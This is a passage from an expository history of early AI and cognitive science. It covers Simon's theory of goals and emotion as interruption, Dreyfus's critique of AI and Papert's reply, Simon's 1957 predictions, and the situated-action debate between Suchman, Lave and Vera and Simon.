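Such a thinker must know when to stop working on a goal. Simon gave four conditions for stopping:

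- The thinker has reached the goal.
- The result is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- Time has run out, in which case the thinker may take the best option found so far.
- The thinker has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

New goals can wait in a queue until the current one ends. Someone who gets thirsty while writing a letter can finish the letter and then have a drink. This works if meeting their needs takes only a small part of people's time and they notice those needs early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while there is still time to find food.

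A single goal can also have several requirements. Simon's example was a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef, legally obtained, with a knife and fork. We would normally say his goal is to satisfy his hunger, but he counts dinner as a success only if it meets all of these requirements. The NSS chess program, with its separate goals, already worked this way. Simon concluded that the programs seemed single-minded mainly because their designers had given them oversimplified goals.

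### Emotion as an interruption

A queue is no use in an emergency, so Simon added an interrupt mechanism. It works like this:

1. While the person pursues one goal, a second process keeps watch for anything urgent. It may run alongside the main work, or the two may take very rapid turns.
2. The second process detects a sudden noise, a bodily need that has passed a certain threshold, or an alarming memory.
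3. It stops the current work and puts a new goal in its place.
4. The person responds to the new goal. The response often arouses the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and Simon assumed that this arousal produces the feeling of emotion.
5. Afterwards, the person resumes the earlier work or abandons it.

In this theory, emotion is mostly useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and carries out a long series of actions. Emotion is harmful when the alarm is so persistent that it keeps interrupting the person's response to it.

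The theory also predicts that emotion will fade with practice. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. A skilled cyclist can do both, and so is interrupted less and feels less emotion. Other people are the most unpredictable part of our surroundings, which would explain why dealing with them is so emotional.

But people also learn to notice more social signals that call for a response, which should make being with others more emotional. Simon admitted that his theory did not predict which effect would be stronger. He made a more definite prediction about rats. A hungry rat searching a maze for food can also learn where it will get an electric shock, because the shock interrupts its search. A hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt, so it should learn less about anything that doesn't lead to food.

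Simon deliberately said little about what emotions feel like. He also thought his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion people may feel when listening to music, since that emotion need not interrupt anything. Steady affection for a friend and long periods of low mood seem to fit the theory just as badly. He offered no running program that combined all these parts, so he had not even demonstrated sufficiency.

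Neisser was right that the programs omitted all three features, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that no program could have competing motives. A program can use queues and interrupts, which are ordinary parts of computing, to drop one goal for a more urgent one. This does not settle whether such a program would feel fear. Whether a program could develop as a person does is also still partly open. The AI models of 2026 learn from far more text than anyone could read, so a program can acquire much of its knowledge, but this is not much like a child growing up in a family.

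### Noticing before counting

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made a more sweeping attack. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people think in ways that no program for a digital computer could reproduce. RAND, the institute where Newell and Shaw had worked on the early programs, published his paper. He named three abilities that he thought were uniquely human:

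- **Fringe consciousness** is being affected by things that one isn't attending to, such as a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is seeing what matters in a problem before starting to work through it.
- **Ambiguity tolerance** is making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where it might mean a mile away.

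Dreyfus took much of his evidence from Newell and Simon's own published protocols. In one of them, a chess player says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and then works out how he might win the piece, a rook. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out "counting out". The player describes the moves he is considering, but doesn't mention any search that led him to the rook.

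Dreyfus questioned the idea that the player had first searched unconsciously. He asked why that search did not continue until it found the best move. If it was not good enough to do that, Dreyfus saw no advantage in switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process.

This is a good objection to the idea that players think only by searching through moves. But Dreyfus also thought it impossible that the player had checked the opponent's pieces for defenders, because players consider fewer than a hundred positions before choosing a move. That figure counts positions a player imagines, not glances at the actual board. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and a player can check whether each is defended without imagining any moves.

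Dreyfus then turned to the engineering student's logic exercise. He argued that when the student rejected both forms of rule 8 in one remark, the student had probably seen that the two halves of the expression played the same role.

Dreyfus gave more weight to the student's remark that he should have used rule 6 on only the left side. Newell and Simon had suggested giving GPS some ability to look back at its past actions. Dreyfus compared them to ancient astronomers who added epicycles, or extra circles, to a failing theory of the planets. He argued that a program could not recheck all its past steps every time, so the student must have had some way of selecting the right one. But the student had just taken that step, so a program that reviewed only its latest step would have found it.

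Dreyfus had a better argument about planning. When GPS made a plan, it ignored four of the twelve rules as inessential, but its designers had chosen those four before the program began. Dreyfus thought this choice was the real insight. A program could have sorted the rules itself if someone had told it which features to ignore. For instance, Rule 1 changes only the order of the letters, so a program told to ignore order could have classed that rule as inessential. But GPS had no way to decide that the order was unimportant.

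Newell and Simon also concluded from the exercise that a person's free behaviour could be understood as the product of "a complex but finite and determinate set of laws". Dreyfus objected that their program had five acknowledged exceptions in a single protocol. He asked readers to imagine Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for a first model of one student, but the objection is a fair reply to a claim about human behaviour in general.

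### Why Dreyfus thought programs would fail

Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle calculate what it does, though he thought this would be impossible in practice. He also pointed out that calculating a process in steps does not show that the process itself happens in steps. A chemical mixture, for example, can reach equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it.

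Dreyfus's main argument for a limit was that everyday situations involve an endless number of facts. Someone betting on a horse would normally consider its age, its jockey and its past results. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, while one that ignored some would sometimes do worse than a person. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this problem by keeping such facts on the fringe of consciousness.

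He found a similar difficulty in language, using an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher on machine translation. The sentence "The box was in the pen" describes where a boy found the toy box he was looking for. Readers know that this pen is an enclosure for children, because a toy box would not fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would allow a computer to work this out.

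### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of judging the whole field by its earliest and simplest programs. Dreyfus had emphasized a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old beginner beat NSS, and had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

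Papert also identified two general mistakes in Dreyfus's reasoning. The first, which he called the "superhuman human" fallacy, was to expect a perfection from machines that people don't have. A program that ignores some facts about a horse race will sometimes lose to a person, but people also ignore facts and sometimes lose to other people.

The second was the "unthinkable" fallacy, in which someone can't imagine a procedure and concludes that none exists. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would get stuck if the meaning of each word depended on the other words around it. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone is enough to find x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1.

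Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved his case, but he did not show that the programs of 1968 could understand ordinary language. The chess game is also poor evidence about human thinking. Papert himself insisted that whether a machine can do a job is a different question from whether it does it the way people do. Hao Wang's theorem-proving program illustrates the difference. According to Dreyfus, it took less than five minutes to prove all 52 of the *Principia* theorems that had been given to the Logic Theorist, and it used no heuristics.

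Simon answered the problem of noticing by arguing that a program can recognise things as well as search. He and his colleagues later wrote programs that recognised familiar groups of chess pieces. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, explained that recognition can feel immediate because people are aware of what they have recognised but usually not of the features they recognised it by. A player can therefore notice an undefended rook without being able to say how. This explanation keeps Dreyfus's distinction between noticing and counting out, but removes the reason for thinking that only people can notice.

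The evidence therefore supports Dreyfus on what the early programs left out, but it now weighs strongly against his claim about digital computers in general. Language models that run on digital computers can easily identify which kind of pen would hold a toy box. But nobody had to give them a list of facts about boxes and pens, so their success does not show that handwritten rules would have been enough.

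Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later wrote about the difference between approaches to AI in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay that traces two opposed visions of what computers could be back to the early 1950s.

### The ten-year predictions

Dreyfus began his paper with four predictions from a 1957 talk by Simon, who expected all of them to come true within ten years.

| Prediction | What happened |
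|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Not by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Not by 1967. AI systems had done so many times by the end of 2026 |
| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear success by 1967, and the answer depends on which critics one asks |
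| Most theories in psychology would be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Not by 1967. Many psychologists adopted the language of information processing, but few wrote programs |

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the predictions about mathematics and music, adding that the necessary problem-solving power would require "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. This was a serious misjudgement, even though computers eventually succeeded at chess and mathematics. Deep Blue's victory did not support their theory of human thinking, because the machine examined millions of positions a second, far more than a person can.

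Dreyfus also accused Simon of hiding the difficulties, complaining that Simon and Simon's 1962 article on checkmates made it seem as if the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert replied that the article was about rules for people to follow by hand, and that it stated the rules' limits clearly. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing programs' chess mediocre in another article. Papert's defence of Simon's honesty is convincing, but it doesn't vindicate the predictions.

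Other people exaggerated what computers had achieved. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for discovering a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are identical and the base angles are equal.

Dreyfus pointed out that the Greek mathematician Pappus already knew this proof in about AD 300. According to Papert, the first version of the story involved researchers working through a set of rules by hand in 1956, not a running program, and the story grew as people repeated it.

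### Canoes and cottage cheese

In the 1980s, another group of critics argued that the simulations treated too much of thinking as happening inside the head. They emphasised *situated action*, the idea that what people do depends on their particular circumstances and the people around them. Two of the group's best-known books were by Lucy Suchman, who studied how people use machines, and Jean Lave, who studied everyday learning.

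Suchman argued in 1987 that plans help people prepare for an action and explain it afterwards, but do not control it as it happens. In one of her examples, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once the boat is in the current, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill.

Lave argued in 1988 that what people do depends on the relation between them and their setting, and that they do not simply carry facts from one situation to another. A story often used to make this point involves someone who needs three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Multiplying the fractions gives three-eighths of a cup, which is awkward to measure. The person instead measures out half a cup, spreads it into a circle and cuts away a quarter with a knife, without multiplying the fractions.

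Vera and Simon replied that Suchman's idea of a plan was too narrow. A plan can be a strategy for choosing each action in response to what is happening at the time, rather than a fixed list of actions. A good plan for the rapids therefore includes ways of recovering when the canoe leaves its intended route. They added that a canoeist who expected to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out.

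That is a reasonable answer about plans, but giving it means partly accepting Suchman's point. If a plan leaves most decisions until the canoe is in the water, the plan alone will not explain what the canoeist does.

### A program that looks at the puzzle

To show that a program could rely on its surroundings, Vera and Simon described two ways of solving the Tower of Hanoi. In the first, the program keeps a list of goals in memory and could solve the puzzle without looking at it. If someone secretly moved a disc, it would be lost. In the second, the program looks at the discs before each move and follows these steps:

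1. Find the largest disc that is not yet on the goal peg.
2. If it can legally go there, move it.
3. If not, find the largest disc in the way and try to move that one to the remaining peg.
4. If that disc can't move either, deal with whatever is blocking it in the same way.
5. After making a move, look at the puzzle again and start from step 1.

The second program needs no list of unfinished goals, so if someone interrupts it or rearranges the discs, it carries on from the current position. Beginners often work in a similar way and tend to move towards planning with whole towers as they gain experience. People can therefore rely on their surroundings at one stage of learning and on stored plans at another.

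In Jill Larkin's study of coffee-making, 70 of 100 errors happened because something important was hidden, such as whether the coffee pot was already full. Larkin's program, which solved problems by responding to what was in view, would probably have trouble in the same situations.

Vera and Simon also looked at programs that supporters of situated action had offered as alternatives to symbolic ones. Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin. It does not plan ahead, and it identifies objects by their role at the moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Rodney Brooks built robots with layers of control and no central map. One layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore.

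Vera and Simon argued that all of these systems use symbols, because they have internal patterns that stand for things and affect what the system does. A label such as "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol, although it can refer to different bees at different times. They even believed that a neural network that steered a driverless vehicle was symbolic, though they did not argue for this.

This definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a working control system it would exclude. That makes their claim that situated action is symbolic easier to defend, but less informative about how people think. Knowing that both GPS and an obstacle-avoiding robot use symbols does not help a psychologist decide which of them is more like a person.

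William Clancey made a related objection in the same issue of the journal. His reply, also titled *Situated Action* (Clancey, 1993), rejected the idea that brain processes are similar in kind to the symbols people create. He argued that the examples given of symbols, including words, smoke signals and maps in the brain, may work in very different ways. A later assessment, *Situated cognition*, accepts that Vera and Simon answered many of their opponents' claims but argues that they overlooked an important version of the opposing case.

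The critics were right that the early programs neglected people's surroundings. GPS did not distinguish an expression on the blackboard from one held in the head. But the second Tower of Hanoi program is good evidence against the claim that symbolic programs cannot take surroundings into account. The driverless vehicle Navlab also suggests that reacting and planning work well together. Its neural network could follow a road, but a separate system with a map had to decide where to turn.

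A puzzle with pegs is a much weaker test of Suchman's account of how people come to understand one another, because the solver doesn't interact with anyone. Lave's argument also limits how far one can generalise from a laboratory protocol, since someone who multiplies fractions on paper may still divide food with a knife in the kitchen instead of calculating. Vera and Simon agreed that people often fail to use what they learned at school in everyday life, but said that this had no bearing on whether they think with symbols.
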